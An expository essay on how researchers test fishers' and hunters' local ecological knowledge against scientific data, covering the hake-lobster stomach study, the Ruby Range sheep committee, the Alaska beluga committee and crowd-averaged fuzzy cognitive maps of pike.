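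The hake study used peer nomination, in which people who do the same work name the experts among them. Researchers randomly sampled 174 of the area's 304 lobster licence holders, and 127 agreed to a telephone interview. Each could name up to five other people who knew the most about the local fishing grounds. They named 138 people, of whom 53 were named first at least twice or named at least three times in any position. Fourteen of the 53 fished from the two harbour areas where worry about hake was strongest, and 12 of them gave long interviews and marked sites on nautical charts. The researchers accepted a site and season only if at least three experts had independently linked them with hake eating young lobster.

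Peer nomination is better than interviewing whoever turns up, because researchers can say whom the experts represent and why they chose them. But it measures reputation, which may depend on more than knowledge. Davis and colleagues warn that the method can miss people on the margins of the community. Only one woman was mentioned, and she owned a fish plant. Some fishers refused to name anyone because they thought everybody was about equally knowledgeable.

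For comparison, the researchers held an open meeting and asked the fishers there to choose sites. These volunteers picked three sites in water 30 to 40 metres deep, while the nominated experts picked three at 15 to 30 metres.

### What was in the stomachs

Crews caught 3,093 hake in 2001 and 2002. They used gill nets because hake hauled up quickly in a trawl often vomit. Only about 3 per cent of the hake they caught had vomited. They found no lobster in any stomach. The hake had mostly eaten herring and mackerel.

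The right-hand column of the table gives the highest share of hake with lobster in their stomachs that would still leave a 5 per cent chance of finding none.

| Sampling period | Who chose the sites | Stomachs examined | Empty | Highest rate that fits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2001 | Volunteers | 1,607 | 51% | 1 in 540 |
| July 2002 | Nominated experts | 156 | 62% | 1 in 50 |
| September 2002 | Both groups | 1,232 | 29% | 1 in 410 |
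| All periods | | 2,995 | 43% | 1 in 1,000 |

The nominated experts had expected plenty of hake at their sites in July. Crews set nets there 42 times and caught 159 fish, according to *St. Georges Bay Fish Harvesters’ Ecological Knowledge and White Hake (Urophycis tenuis)* (Watts, MacPherson and colleagues, 2003). The same number of sets at the volunteers' sites the previous September had caught 1,618. When crews returned to the experts' sites in September 2002, they caught hake at about the same rate as in deeper water. The experts had therefore picked good sites, but were apparently wrong about July. That year may have been unusual, or their knowledge of July may have been out of date, since the fishery had been closed for seven years.

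The crews also kept other fish, and some of these did contain lobster. Ruddle and Davis (2011), in *What is “Ecological” in Local Ecological Knowledge?*, report young lobsters in 13 of 73 shorthorn sculpins (18 per cent), a spiny fish with no commercial value. With so few sculpins, the true share could be anywhere from about 11 to 28 per cent, but even 11 per cent is more than a hundred times the upper limit for hake.

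### How much a zero can show

If a share *r* of hake have lobster in their stomachs, the chance that *n* hake contain none is

(1 − *r*)ⁿ.

In the 1996 survey, roughly 1 hake in 1,000 contained lobster. At that rate, the chance of finding no lobster in 3,093 hake is 0.999³⁰⁹³, or about 4.5 per cent. Leaving out the fish that had vomited raises it to 5 per cent. Finding none is therefore a little surprising if the old rate was correct, but that rate was uncertain because it came from only three fish. If the true rate was the same in both studies, the chance that all three lobsters found would be in the earlier sample is about 8 per cent, so the results aren't strong evidence that the rates differed.

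Setting the same formula equal to 0.05 and solving for *r* gives an upper limit of about 3/*n*, so a sample of about 3,000 hake with no lobster rules out rates much above 1 in 1,000. This assumes that each fish is independent evidence. But the hake came from only 105 sets of the nets, and fish caught together may have been feeding on the same things, so the true limit is probably somewhat higher.

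The limit is much weaker for July, the season the nominated experts chose. Crews examined only 156 stomachs that month, and about 60 contained any food. A quarter of the July hake were females ready to spawn, and hake eat little until they have finished spawning. The July sample can rule out a rate of 1 hake in 10 eating lobster, but not a rate of 1 in 100. Most of the evidence against the fishers' reports comes from September.

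The study was a reasonable test of the fishers' claim, which was about lobsters one or two moults away from legal size. But the smallest lobsters typically live in water less than 10 metres deep, and nobody set a net in less than 15 metres. Davis and colleagues acknowledge that hake might eat more small lobsters in that shallower water.

They conclude that hake eat too few lobsters to have a measurable effect on the fishery. This is probably right, but the rate alone cannot establish it, because the number of lobsters eaten also depends on how many hake there are and how fast they digest. Suppose there are a million hake, 1 in 1,000 has a lobster in its stomach, and the remains are recognisable for a day. The hake would eat 1,000 lobsters a day, or 150,000 in a 150-day season. Fishers in the southern Gulf of St. Lawrence landed about 20,000 tonnes in 2001, which is probably tens of millions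 of lobsters. There would have to be far more hake for the fishers' fear to be justified.

### How experienced fishers came to be wrong

The fishers had probably seen lobsters in hake. The researchers took two years to examine about 3,000 hake, as many as a fisher might gut in a day. If one hake in 1,000 contains a lobster, that fisher will find three lobsters a day on average and has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, so he can truthfully say that he sees lobsters in hake every day.

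The fisherman wrongly concludes that hake commonly eat lobster, since he has no reason to remember the thousands of hake stomachs without one. Davis and colleagues attribute this to the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A lobster in a hake's stomach is memorable to someone who sells lobsters for a living, especially when catches are falling.

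Some of the lobsters that fishers remembered were probably shrimps. Four hake in the study had eaten *Axius serratus*, a burrowing shrimp that looks very much like a young lobster, especially when half digested. At that rate, a fisher gutting 3,000 hake a day would find about four of these shrimps and three lobsters, and might count all seven as lobsters. When the researchers presented their results to the fishers' association, nobody there had heard of *Axius* or disputed that fishers could have mistaken it for lobster.

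The sculpins surprised the fishers too. Fishers throw sculpins away or use them as lobster bait, so they have no reason to cut one open. They had seen inside the stomachs of a great many hake, which rarely eat lobster, but almost no sculpins, which often do. In Kahneman and Klein's terms, they had quick feedback on where to set a net but none on which fish were eating the lobsters.

The fishers may also have had a financial reason to claim that hake destroy lobsters. Ruddle and Davis point out that the fishers wanted more fishing for hake, which the claim supports, and suggest that it might have been partly a strategic response to the fishers' needs. But three captains volunteered their boats and time for the study, which they would have been less likely to do if they had expected it to prove them wrong. The fishers may have sincerely believed a claim that also served their interests.

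### When experts agree

Ruddle and Davis found "a remarkable degree of unanimity" among the nominated experts. An interviewer who heard the same thing from several respected fishers would naturally become more confident in it, but their agreement is weaker evidence if they could all have made the same mistake.

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false before anyone speaks, and each expert is right 70 per cent of the time. If three experts agree and their errors are independent, the chance that they are right is

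0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) = 0.93.

If the same thing would mislead all three, the second and third add nothing and the chance stays at 0.7. The fishers of St. Georges Bay gutted the same species, did not know about the same shrimp, depended on the same lobster fishery and presumably talked to one another. Asking more fishers would have produced more agreement but very little new evidence. The first two bowhead counts had also agreed closely, because both missed whales in the same way.

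The rule that three experts must independently make a claim doesn't solve this problem. Davis and Wagner adopted it to show that a claim belonged to a shared body of knowledge and was not one person's idea. They accept that something only one person knows may be just as sound.

Prado and colleagues measured agreement and accuracy separately. Of the men they interviewed, 97 per cent said that tapirs were more often found in mature forest than in the regrowth on old farm plots, and 84 per cent agreed on where white-lipped peccaries went. The cameras recorded only five tapirs and no white-lipped peccaries. Agreement tended to be highest for the rarest animals, so the answers that looked most certain were the hardest to check. The men may still have been right about tapirs, which another survey found to be much more common in a neighbouring park.

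On other questions, the men agreed and were right. Every man said that opossums and pacas, which are large rodents, come out at night, and at least 99 per cent of the photographs of each were taken at night. People in the area had hunted these animals or chased them out of their gardens. So when experts agree, an interviewer should ask how each of them learned what they know, and whether they have all seen the same kind of evidence. Someone who learned it another way, such as a biologist who dissects sculpins, may add more than a tenth fisher would.

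### Who tests whom

In the bird study, biologists used their own surveys to judge what Inuit had told them. Ryan Brook and Stéphane McLachlan welcomed the attempt to use local knowledge and did not dispute the particular surveys, but they objected that the biologists had treated the surveys as if they were free of error and had not discussed their limits. They cited disputes over bowheads and caribou in which scientists at first thought local people unreliable but later used local knowledge to correct biases in their own surveys. In a reply subtitled "What Are We Afraid Of?", Gilchrist and Mallory (2007) defended the comparison.

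The murre case shows why the objection matters. "No new colonies" is a negative finding, like "no lobsters", and its reliability depends on how thorough the search was. Surveyors would find it hard to overlook a large murre colony, but only on the stretches of coast they visited. The more of the coast they covered, the less plausible the hunters' explanation becomes, so anyone weighing the two accounts needs to know how much they covered.

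Anthony Davis, who led the hake study, and Kenneth Ruddle have argued for more testing of local knowledge. In *Constructing confidence* (Davis and Ruddle, 2010), they say that agencies and courts judge claims by scientific standards, whether or not that is fair, and that untested claims leave their holders with less power. Their example is the Māori of New Zealand, who sought the return of their traditional fishing rights. Researchers documented what Māori knew about the fisheries and checked it against biological research and the records of early European voyages. This knowledge was then persuasive as legal evidence. Davis and Ruddle also cite an opposing view from Holm, who argues that researchers who record local knowledge from a scientific viewpoint keep only what suits science, and so weaken its holders further.

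The Māori case shows that testing can strengthen people whose claims pass. The fishers of St. Georges Bay lost an argument for catching more hake when their claims were tested, but Davis and Wagner report that the fishers' organisations had accepted from the start that the research might not confirm what they believed. The fishers also learned that sculpins were eating the lobsters, which they would not have found out if researchers had deferred to their opinion.

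The dispute became more heated than the disagreement warranted. *Local Ecological Knowledge (LEK) in Interdisciplinary Research and Application* (Ruddle and Davis, 2013) lists Brook and McLachlan among writers who claim that local knowledge is "incontestably valid". That is unfair, because saying that surveys contain errors does not imply that hunters make none. Brook accused Davis and Ruddle of setting science and local knowledge against each other, and they replied in *A plea for empowerment through rational scepticism* (Davis and Ruddle, 2013). If surveys and local reports can both be wrong, it makes sense to test both.

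Either side must be able to fail a two-way test. The people making a claim should say beforehand what they expect to find, preferably with a rough number. If the fishers had said that 1 hake in 50 was eating lobster, a sample of 149 feeding fish would have given a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that was. The scientists should likewise say how likely their survey is to miss what they are looking for. If a set of cameras has a 5 per cent chance of photographing a cheetah in any month, it has a 54 per cent chance of going a year without a photograph, so a year without one is little reason to doubt a herder who reports cheetahs.

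The reports and the data they are checked against also have to cover the same places and seasons. Prado and colleagues therefore asked about the kinds of forest where they had put their cameras. Even so, only about 38 per cent of the answers on whether animals preferred mature forest or regrowth matched the photographs. Some of the other answers may still have been right, because the researchers had baited the cameras with banana and salt, which could have drawn animals to places they would not otherwise have visited.

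Local knowledge can also test a scientific hypothesis directly. Ruddle had proposed that the monsoon winds determine when small fish are plentiful along the coast of Vietnam, because winds blowing offshore bring nutrients up from deeper water. Ruddle and Davis describe how he checked this by interviewing captains and crews. The fishing seasons they reported mostly fitted the hypothesis, with some exceptions. In one province, anchovy catches peaked between the monsoons and declined as the offshore winds set in. The fishers could not tell Ruddle where the fish spawned or how the eggs drifted, because they never saw either.

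For testing to work in both directions, local people also need a way to check the scientists' claims. Biologists can test a hunter's claim, but a hunter who doubts a survey usually has no aircraft or laboratory to test it with. The bowhead hunters could insist on a new kind of survey because their own institutions ran the census. In St. Georges Bay, the fishers chose the sites and supplied the boats, while the researchers dissected the stomachs and presented the results at meetings of the fishers' association. An agency could go further by setting aside part of its survey budget for places and seasons that local people choose, and by agreeing with them beforehand which results would change the quota.

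## Ruby Range sheep: what was lost when testimony had to become numbers

Researchers could test what the fishers said about hake by cutting open fish, but hunters in the south-west Yukon, in northern Canada, made a claim about a time when nobody was counting the animals. In autumn 1995 the Kluane First Nation, an Indigenous community in the village of Burwash Landing, called a meeting because its hunters thought the herd of Dall sheep in the nearby Ruby Range was collapsing. Dall sheep are the white mountain sheep of Alaska and north-western Canada. The meeting led to the Ruby Range Sheep Steering Committee, on which First Nation hunters and elders sat for nearly three years with government biologists, environmental groups and outfitters, who guide paying trophy hunters.

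The anthropologist Paul Nadasdy took part in all its meetings. In *Reevaluating the Co-Management Success Story* (2003) he calls the process "in many ways, a dismal failure", although several of the biologists held it up as a model.

The members disagreed from the start. Biologists and outfitters thought the decline was fairly small and would reverse itself. They blamed a run of bad weather, perhaps made worse by predators and low-flying aircraft, and opposed any limit on hunting. Kluane hunters said the herd had been shrinking since the 1960s and was now in crisis. They blamed mainly hunting, especially by outfitters, and wanted a ban or at least a quota. They said they had already stopped hunting sheep in the range.

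### A hundred missing sheep

The committee's members managed to combine their knowledge in an important way only once. In July 1996 biologists counted the sheep from a helicopter and found 147 fewer than the year before, a fall of almost 26 per cent, which implies counts of about 565 in 1995 and 418 in 1996. For comparison, *Demographic characteristics of an unhunted Dall sheep (Ovis dalli dalli) population* describes a herd in Kluane National Park that fell by 28 per cent between its highest and lowest counts, but over six years.

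The biologists already distrusted their count. They had flown in July instead of June, and there was still snow on the mountains, which makes white sheep hard to see. That autumn one of the outfitters had his eight guides count sheep too. Their numbers were close to the biologists' except in one subzone, a small area the government uses to manage game. The guides saw about 100 sheep there, while the helicopter crew had seen none. The outfitter and the biologists decided that these sheep had been outside the study area in July and had come back by the hunting season. In January 1997 the biologists told the committee that the problem was with the survey, not the herd.

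This was probably right. The 100 sheep account for about two-thirds of the shortfall, and snow or ordinary variation could explain the other 47. The close match in the other subzones was another reason to believe the guides. But the explanation works only if those sheep were inside the study area during the biologists' 1995 aerial survey. If they were always elsewhere at survey time, they were missing from both counts and cannot explain the difference. A guides' count from autumn 1995 would have helped to settle this, but Nadasdy mentions none.

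### The target of 1,314

The committee also had to agree on how many sheep a healthy herd would have. Every hunter who spoke to it said that there had once been many more sheep and that the decline had begun well before 1974, when biologists made their first survey. Some elders remembered the range as it was in the 1920s. After long debate the committee chose to restore the herd to its 1980 level of 1,314, the highest number anyone had counted from the air. First Nation members thought this much too low, because by 1980 the decline was already well under way. They gave in because the biologists would not go higher. The biologists had no independent way to verify that the herd had ever been larger.

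Memories of abundance call for caution. The hake fishers were sincere and unanimous but mistaken. Kluane hunters regularly share what they see on the land, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among separate witnesses. One elder, Dick Dickson, said that game had been even scarcer when the Alaska Highway was built in the early 1940s. If that was true of sheep, the herd may have fallen, recovered and fallen again, and there is no single earlier number to restore.

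However, the rule that only verifiable testimony counts made 1,314 sheep the ceiling, only because biologists arrived late. Their count shows that the range could support at least that many sheep, but it is no evidence that the range had never held more. The committee could have set the target at "at least 1,314" and agreed to reconsider it once the herd got there, without anyone having to accept a figure from memory.

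The biologists' own surveys already showed a worryingly large loss of sheep. In 1997 the committee treated 12 sheep as 2 per cent of the herd, which implies a herd of about 600. If that figure covers the same area as the 1980 count, the herd had shrunk by more than half in 17 years. The older testimony would have made the loss look even larger.

Later surveys have not settled who was right about the years before 1974. *Status of thinhorn sheep in Game Management Zone 5, 2014-2016* (Hegel, Russell and O'Donoghue, 2018) reports 3,766 sheep in the much larger zone that includes the Ruby Range, almost the same as the 3,780 in 1974. That counts against a lasting collapse across the zone since 1974, though gains in one range could have offset losses in another. Biologists noticed a new decline in the Kluane region in 2022. Eye on the Arctic's *Biologists find 'concerning' decline in Dall sheep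 numbers in Yukon's Kluane region* (2023) reports a slight recovery a year later in the two areas they had surveyed first, along with a biologist's warning that one year is not enough to show a turnaround.

### How a story becomes a table entry

Wildlife agencies need knowledge that strangers can read and compare, a quality Scott calls legibility. In *The Anti-politics of TEK*, Nadasdy argues that people who collect hunters' testimony for an agency "distil" it, keeping whatever fits the agency's existing methods and discarding the rest as irrelevant.

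Douglas Dickson spoke about the White River country, north of the Ruby Range near the Alaska border. In 1953, when he was 13, he could sit on a mountain there and count 600 sheep, and twenty years later he could still count 600. On some 20 trips as a guide, he had always got a sheep within a day. By 1988, another hunter was struggling to find any in the same place. In Dickson's story, the decline showed in how long it took to find a sheep. The time a skilled guide needs is a rough measure of how many sheep there are, much like a fisher's catch per day. Someone putting the story into a table would record 600 sheep for both 1953 and 1973, and might leave out the search times.

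A table entry also leaves out the season and the route. Kluane hunters see sheep throughout the year, on the lambing cliffs in spring, at mineral licks and on their winter range. Each hunter covers different places. Suppose one crosses a valley in August and sees 40 sheep, and another crosses it in March and sees none. Both are right, and together they have learned something about how the sheep move. If the table lists only the valley and the two numbers, the hunters seem to contradict each other. One biologist told Nadasdy that such knowledge was "too fluid and dependent upon individuals" to combine with science.

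Turning testimony into numbers also leaves out the observer's skill. Frank Joe, an elder, said he had looked carefully at the head of Marshall Creek and seen no sheep. He added that he could spot an animal from across a lake, saying, "I'm trained for that." His report of no sheep is informative only because he would probably have seen them. Nadasdy was always the last to see an animal when he went out with experienced hunters, but a zero from him would look the same in a table as a zero from Joe.

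Hunters' ideas about how sheep live together, and about what people owe them, were the hardest to translate into numbers. The Yukon's "full curl" rule lets licensed hunters shoot only rams whose horns have grown a full circle, which usually takes eight or nine years. Kluane members objected that old rams teach younger ones how to mate and survive. One person compared shooting them to killing off all the elders in a community. The members wanted a quota instead, which would spread the kill across ages. The biologists searched the scientific literature and found no evidence against the rule, and the committee never seriously considered changing it.

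Nadasdy points out that biologists accept a very similar argument against shooting ewes, because killing a ewe also means losing all her future lambs. Biologists can calculate that loss from birth and survival rates, but they had no figure for what a young ram learns from an old one. The hunters' idea could still be studied scientifically. Researchers have made similar claims about elephants, and biologists could have compared young rams in heavily hunted herds with those in the protected herd in the national park. But in a list of management options, the hunters' objection would have appeared only as a preference for quotas, without the reason for it. The Yukon now advises limiting the number of full-curl rams that licensed hunters take each year to 4 per cent of the sheep population, not counting lambs. According to Hegel and colleagues, this limit is meant to protect the herd's age structure,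 so the government now shares part of the hunters' concern, though not their reason for it.

Some elders also found it disrespectful to blame the decline on weather, because it implied that sheep were too stupid to look after themselves in their own homeland. Spak, in *The Position of Indigenous Knowledge in Canadian Co-management Organizations*, describes a similar difficulty with caribou. Elders of the Dene, another northern people, say that hunters must respect the animals if the hunt is to last. Many biologists regard this as a religious belief and think they should separate it from the facts. But respect also governs how people hunt, so a biologist who leaves it out loses some information about how many animals hunters will kill.

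The committee ended up judging what was left of the testimony as if it were a poor survey. Biologists said that hunters could not detect a population change because they did not count systematically at the same time each year. Hunters replied that the biologists counted lambs in June, before many of them died. Both criticisms were fair. Hegel and colleagues now rely on counts that exclude lambs, partly for the reason the hunters gave, though they cite other biologists for it.

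### Power or checkability?

The hunters had put much of what they knew into dates, places and numbers, and the committee still made almost no use of it, so lost detail cannot be the whole explanation. Nadasdy concludes that the remaining obstacle was political. The Yukon had only 20 outfitters, but they were well organised, and at least two members of its legislature were former outfitters, including the government leader. Biologists could believe the elders and still be unable to act on what they said. A biologist who backed a hunting ban on the elders' word would have had no survey to defend it with. He might have lost his job, and the government would have ignored him anyway.

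The missing sheep are his best evidence. The biologists accepted the outfitter's figure without asking for further proof, although he made his living from sheep hunting and so had a clear motive to report plenty of them. They also settled the matter with him privately, so Kluane members had no chance to question the figure. Some Kluane members already suspected that the others were dismissing their views for political or racial reasons, and this seemed to confirm their suspicion.

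But the outfitter's claim was also much easier to check. His guides had counted in the same year and by the same subzones as the biologists, and the two sets of numbers agreed almost everywhere. The biologists had reasons of their own to doubt the survey, and they could fly again the next summer. They couldn't check an elder's memory of the 1950s in these ways. Even a committee with no outfitters on it might have treated the two claims differently.

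Power also isn't needed to explain why biologists doubted that hunting was the main cause. They told the committee that most of Alaska's sheep populations had fallen by 40 to 70 per cent, even in places with little or no hunting. That is decent evidence for weather or another widespread cause, though hunting could still have slowed the recovery.

Difficulty of checking is a poor explanation for why the committee set aside Dickson's account of the White River. He described a decline after 1973, and biologists had surveyed that area in 1974 and 1993. Comparing their two counts could have shown whether sheep had declined, though not why. Hoefs (1975), in *Sheep Surveys and Evaluation of Present Harvests in Southwestern Yukon*, put 865 sheep on a range by the Alaska border that includes Rabbit Mountain. Dickson had been counting near Rabbit Creek, and if this was the same country, his 600 sheep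 were quite plausible. Yet the committee confined itself to the biologists' regular study area, because they said they knew too little about the rest.

Biologists had been willing to work with less evidence when an outfitter raised the concern. *Snow depth as a likely factor contributing to decline of sheep population* begins with an outfitter in another Yukon range who noticed fewer sheep in 1983 and 1984. The only earlier count there dated from 1976. Her case was stronger in one respect, because the average age of sheep killed by hunters had also dropped. But that record existed because licensed hunters have to report their kills, and First Nation hunters do not. The government also decides where its survey helicopters fly. A rule that accepts only verifiable claims therefore favours people whose activities already produce records, even when everyone applies it honestly.

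Checkability explains least about how the committee divided up the hunt, because no survey can show who should get the few sheep that can be killed. The committee recommended voluntary limits that would hold the total kill to 2 per cent of the herd. Outfitters could take the whole 2 per cent, other Yukon residents were to stop hunting sheep there, and First Nation hunters were not to resume. The agreement fell apart when members learned that one outfitter had killed 17 sheep in 1997 after promising to stop at 12. The broken promise mattered even though killing 17 sheep, about 3 per cent of a herd of 600, may have done little harm.

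Each explanation seems right about different decisions. The lack of any way to check the earlier numbers is enough to explain why biologists would not set a target above 1,314. Power better explains who got the sheep, and perhaps why nobody tried harder to find evidence. Outfitters' old records, dated photographs or separate interviews with hunters might have narrowed down the earlier numbers, but Nadasdy describes no search for such evidence.

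By spring 1998 the government had acted on one of the committee's 24 recommendations, a limit on all-terrain vehicles that it had already been considering. Several biologists still thought it an achievement that the groups had talked civilly in one room. The committee may have done the Kluane members some harm. When they tried to protect the sheep through their land claim, government negotiators refused, saying the committee already existed for that purpose. Nadasdy thinks the remedy is to give First Nations the power to decide and not just to advise. The Kluane land settlement of 2003 went some way towards this. It gave the Kluane people the right to make wildlife regulations on more than 350 square miles, according to Natcher's review of Nadasdy's book *Hunters and Bureaucrats*.

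### A committee that worked

Nadasdy wrote that he had never seen a published account of co-management failing in the North, and he was suspicious of all the success stories. Co-management means that a government and the people who use a resource share responsibility for it. The Alaska Beluga Whale Committee is one of the better-documented successes. Hunters, scientists and officials founded it in 1988 to look after belugas (small white whales) and manage the hunt. *Alaska Beluga Whale Committee* (Frost, Gray and colleagues, 2021), written entirely by insiders, explains how it runs.

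Scientists and government managers are full voting members alongside the hunters, but only hunters may vote on hunting. The committee meets once a year, usually in November, when most of the hunting is over. Delegates from the villages report their catch and anything unusual they have seen. In 2019, 28 of the 35 to 40 members were hunter-delegates, so the scientists were in the minority. Many members have served for ten years or more. Members plan the research and do the committee's work without a hired director.

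This arrangement lets hunters' observations inform research. Hunters in Norton Sound thought that the belugas they saw in spring and autumn might belong to different stocks, because the whales differed in size and behaviour. This was a pointer, in the sense used earlier. Hunters have since supplied more than 2,000 skin samples for genetic analysis, which shows that whales from other stocks enter the sound in some autumns.

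The committee also uses skill that hunters never have to put into words. Scientists had repeatedly failed to attach satellite tags to belugas of the eastern Bering Sea stock. They had only short visits to try, and the whales and the weather were unpredictable. In 2012 a hunter the committee had trained netted and tagged one near Nome, and tags he attached provide the only tracking data for that stock. He could wait for the right day and use what he knew about belugas without explaining it, and the agency got its numbers from the tag.

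Hunters and scientists also tested the aerial counts. In Bristol Bay, they collected beluga skin samples over ten years and estimated the population from the DNA, as in the Baffin Bay bear survey. The estimate for 2011 was 1,928 belugas, which was consistent with the aerial surveys and did not depend on guessing how many whales were under water when the aircraft passed.

*Integration or co-optation?* (2007), an earlier study that Frost co-wrote, found that hunters often saw science as a tool of state control, but also that members genuinely shared power and made decisions openly. It attributes the shared power and openness to relationships built over many years, and says short projects are unlikely to achieve the same. The Ruby Range committee lasted less than three years. Seats on the committee would not have been enough to save it. Spak describes a caribou board on which eight of the 13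 members represented Indigenous communities, but it could only advise governments, and the communities were not parties to the agreement that created it.

The beluga committee also had an easier task. It faced no rival group of trophy hunters with friends in government. The federal government had no regular survey of these belugas for hunters to dispute, and for stocks with population estimates, catches averaged about 2 per cent of the population or less. For years the committee received about $200,000 annually by submitting short, simple proposals. Since 2011 it has had to compete for federal money, and its proposals have grown from about 10 pages to about 75, with every expense itemised. Frost and colleagues say that the federal fisheries agency now behaves more like a funder than a partner.

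Kotzebue Sound, in north-western Alaska, is the committee's closest parallel to the Ruby Range. Belugas were abundant there until their numbers dropped sharply after 1983, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how many there were before. Elders and hunters began meeting in 2015 to work out how to bring them back. At a 2016 workshop, elder hunters drafted a plan with advice from scientists, including safe zones and times when people should not hunt. They did not first have to prove how many whales there had been, because the people who remembered the whales were also the ones giving up part of the hunt, and there was no outfitter to demand evidence.

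## Pike and striped bass: weighting fishers who disagree

Kluane hunters largely agreed about the Ruby Range sheep, so the committee could compare one local account with the biologists'. Fishers often disagree. An angler may blame a poor pike season on too many anglers, while the manager of the same club blames the loss of reed beds. An agency that wants to check a fisheries model against what these people know has to decide how to combine their accounts and how much weight to give each.

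Researchers in Germany and Massachusetts tried to do this with fuzzy cognitive maps. A fuzzy cognitive map is a diagram in which arrows connect the factors that a person thinks affect something, such as a fish population. Each arrow has a sign, showing whether more of one factor means more or less of the other, and a weight for the strength of the effect. According to *Participatory Development and Analysis of a Fuzzy Cognitive Map*, Kosko developed the method from Axelrod's cognitive maps, which represented social scientific knowledge.

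### From arrows to forecasts

A computer can turn a map into forecasts. Every factor has a level, and at each step the computer works out a new level from the old ones:

*A*ᵢ(*k* + 1) = *f*(*A*ᵢ(*k*) + Σⱼ *w*ⱼᵢ*A*ⱼ(*k*)).

Here *A*ᵢ(*k*) is the level of factor *i* at step *k*, and *w*ⱼᵢ is the weight of the arrow from factor *j* to factor *i*. Each factor keeps its present level and adds the influence of every factor with an arrow to it. The function *f* then squeezes the result into a fixed range. The striped bass study used the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which keeps levels between −1 and 1, with 0 as the starting point.

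Suppose an angler draws three factors. Underwater plants help pike (+0.75), angling pressure harms them (−0.75), and more pike attract more anglers (+0.25). To model an increase in plants, the computer holds plants at 1 and starts the other two at 0. After one step, pike are at tanh(0.75) = 0.64 and angling is still at 0. After two steps, pike are at tanh(0.64 + 0.75) = 0.88 and angling is at tanh(0.25 × 0.64) = 0.16. Pike peak at 0.91 on the third step, then fall as more anglers arrive, and settle at 0.74 with angling at 0.72.

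If the angler had left out the arrow from pike to angling, pike would have settled at 0.93. One missing arrow can therefore change a forecast a good deal. The numbers are only relative, so 0.74 doesn't mean 74 per cent more pike.

### What a map captures

*The structure and function of angler mental models about fish population ecology* (Gray, Hilsberg and colleagues, 2015) describes how German anglers drew their maps. At workshops of about four hours, each angler watched a short demonstration, then laid out 19 cards with factors such as prey fish, hiding places and angling pressure on a table. He joined the cards with arrows marked with one or two pluses or minuses. The researchers later coded one mark as 0.25 and two as 0.75.

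This is a good way to collect what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, which people can state when asked the right question. The angler can use everyday words and consider one link at a time. The computer then works out what all the links imply together, which few people could do in their heads.

The method is much worse at capturing skill in reading a situation. An angler who can tell from the look of the water where pike will be can record this only as an arrow from turbidity to pike. The arrow has the same weight in April and October, and in every lake. Arrows also can't show that reeds help only up to a point, or that the angler is sure of one arrow and guessing at another. Anglers could write extra factors on blank cards, but fewer than 2 per cent did. The 19 cards provided may have covered everything important, since focus groups of anglers and experts had helped to choose them,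 or people may mostly use the cards they are given.

Gray and colleagues also found that the most committed anglers drew simpler maps that did not look much like those of fisheries scientists. But when the researchers ran the maps, these anglers' forecasts were similar to the scientists', especially if the anglers fished for pike. Similarly, Polanyi's cyclist can ride well with the wrong theory of balance. Someone who compares only the maps' arrows may underrate an angler whose expectations are sound.

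### The pike crowd

The German maps dated from 2010. The team had collected them for a different project and then put them aside, according to *A long road to shared understanding*, by Arlinghaus, Gray and colleagues. In *Wisdom of Stakeholder Crowds in Complex Social-ecological Systems*, Aminpour, Gray and colleagues (2020) used them to ask whether a crowd of non-scientists could produce an account as good as the scientists'. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of Stakeholders to Understand Social-Ecological Systems* (Aminpour Mohammadabadi, 2020) gives the full figures. The crowd had 218 members: 135 ordinary anglers, 52 managers of angling clubs and 31 fisheries managers, who look after the clubs' waters. Seventeen fisheries scientists drew their own maps, which the researchers averaged into a reference map.

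The researchers averaged the maps within each of the three groups, then took the median of the three averages for each arrow. They compared this pooled map with the reference map, counting only arrows with a weight of at least 0.33. About 70 per cent of the strong arrows that appeared in either map appeared in both. The figure was between 53 and 63 per cent for each group's own average map, and about 30 per cent for random maps. The pooled map also came closest to the scientists' forecasts across 10,000 random scenarios. By the scientists' standard, anglers had put too much weight on angling pressure, and both kinds of manager had put too much on habitat.

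These results measure agreement with scientists. Aminpour Mohammadabadi acknowledges that the reference map may not be the best possible account of pike, or even reflect the best known science. The scientists included PhD students, and all 17 came from two institutions. If anglers knew something about pike that the scientists had missed, the study would have counted it as an error, just as the Barrow whaling captains would have scored badly in 1977 if the people who ran the census had graded them.

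The anglers were also unusually likely to agree with scientists. German anglers normally take a 30-hour course to get a licence, and 85 per cent of the fisheries managers had trained for that role. Gray and colleagues wrote to all 461 angling clubs in Lower Saxony. Only 41 expressed interest, and the researchers chose 17 of these, partly for their interest in learning more about managing pike. The result is still useful where no scientist has studied a lake, because it gives a manager some reason to think that a pooled map from trained anglers will resemble what a team of scientists would have drawn.

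### Why averaging helps

The idea that a crowd can beat its members goes back at least to Francis Galton. He collected 787 guesses of an ox's weight at a country fair in 1906 and, as Arlinghaus and colleagues tell it, the average was only one pound off. The arithmetic behind this holds for any set of estimates. If *θ* is the truth, *x*ᵢ is one person's estimate and *x̄* is the average of *n* estimates, then

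(*x̄* − *θ*)² = (1/*n*)Σ(*x*ᵢ − *θ*)² − (1/*n*)Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)².

The squared error of a crowd's average estimate equals the average squared error of its members minus the spread of their estimates. Suppose the truth is 10 and three people say 8, 9 and 16. Their squared errors are 4, 1 and 36, which average 13.67. Their average estimate is 11, and the spread is the average of their squared distances from it, which are 9, 4 and 25, or 12.67. The crowd's squared error is 13.67 − 12.67 = 1. The third person is the worst judge of the three, but he guesses too high while the others guess too low, so leaving him out would move the average to 8.5 and raise the squared error to 2.25.

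Under the identity, more disagreement does not always make the crowd more accurate. If the third person says 22, the spread rises to 40.67, but the members' average squared error rises to 49.67, so the crowd's squared error is 9. People who agree can also be wrong. If they all say 14, there is no spread to subtract, and the crowd is exactly as wrong as each of them, as happened with the fishers who were sure that hake eat lobsters. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) found that agreement among experts does not predict how well a panel performs.

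Very large errors are also common. *Fat Tails in Human Judgment* examined more than 169,000 estimates and forecasts and found far more extreme ones than a bell curve allows. A few extreme guesses can greatly shift an average. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, argues that averages of single-number forecasts can therefore get worse as a panel grows or becomes more diverse. Extreme guesses affect a median much less.

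### How more people can do worse

Aminpour and his colleagues drew random samples of different sizes from the 218 people. When they averaged everyone's maps together, the error fell at first and then rose as the sample grew. The error always fell with larger samples if they averaged within each group first and then took the median across groups.

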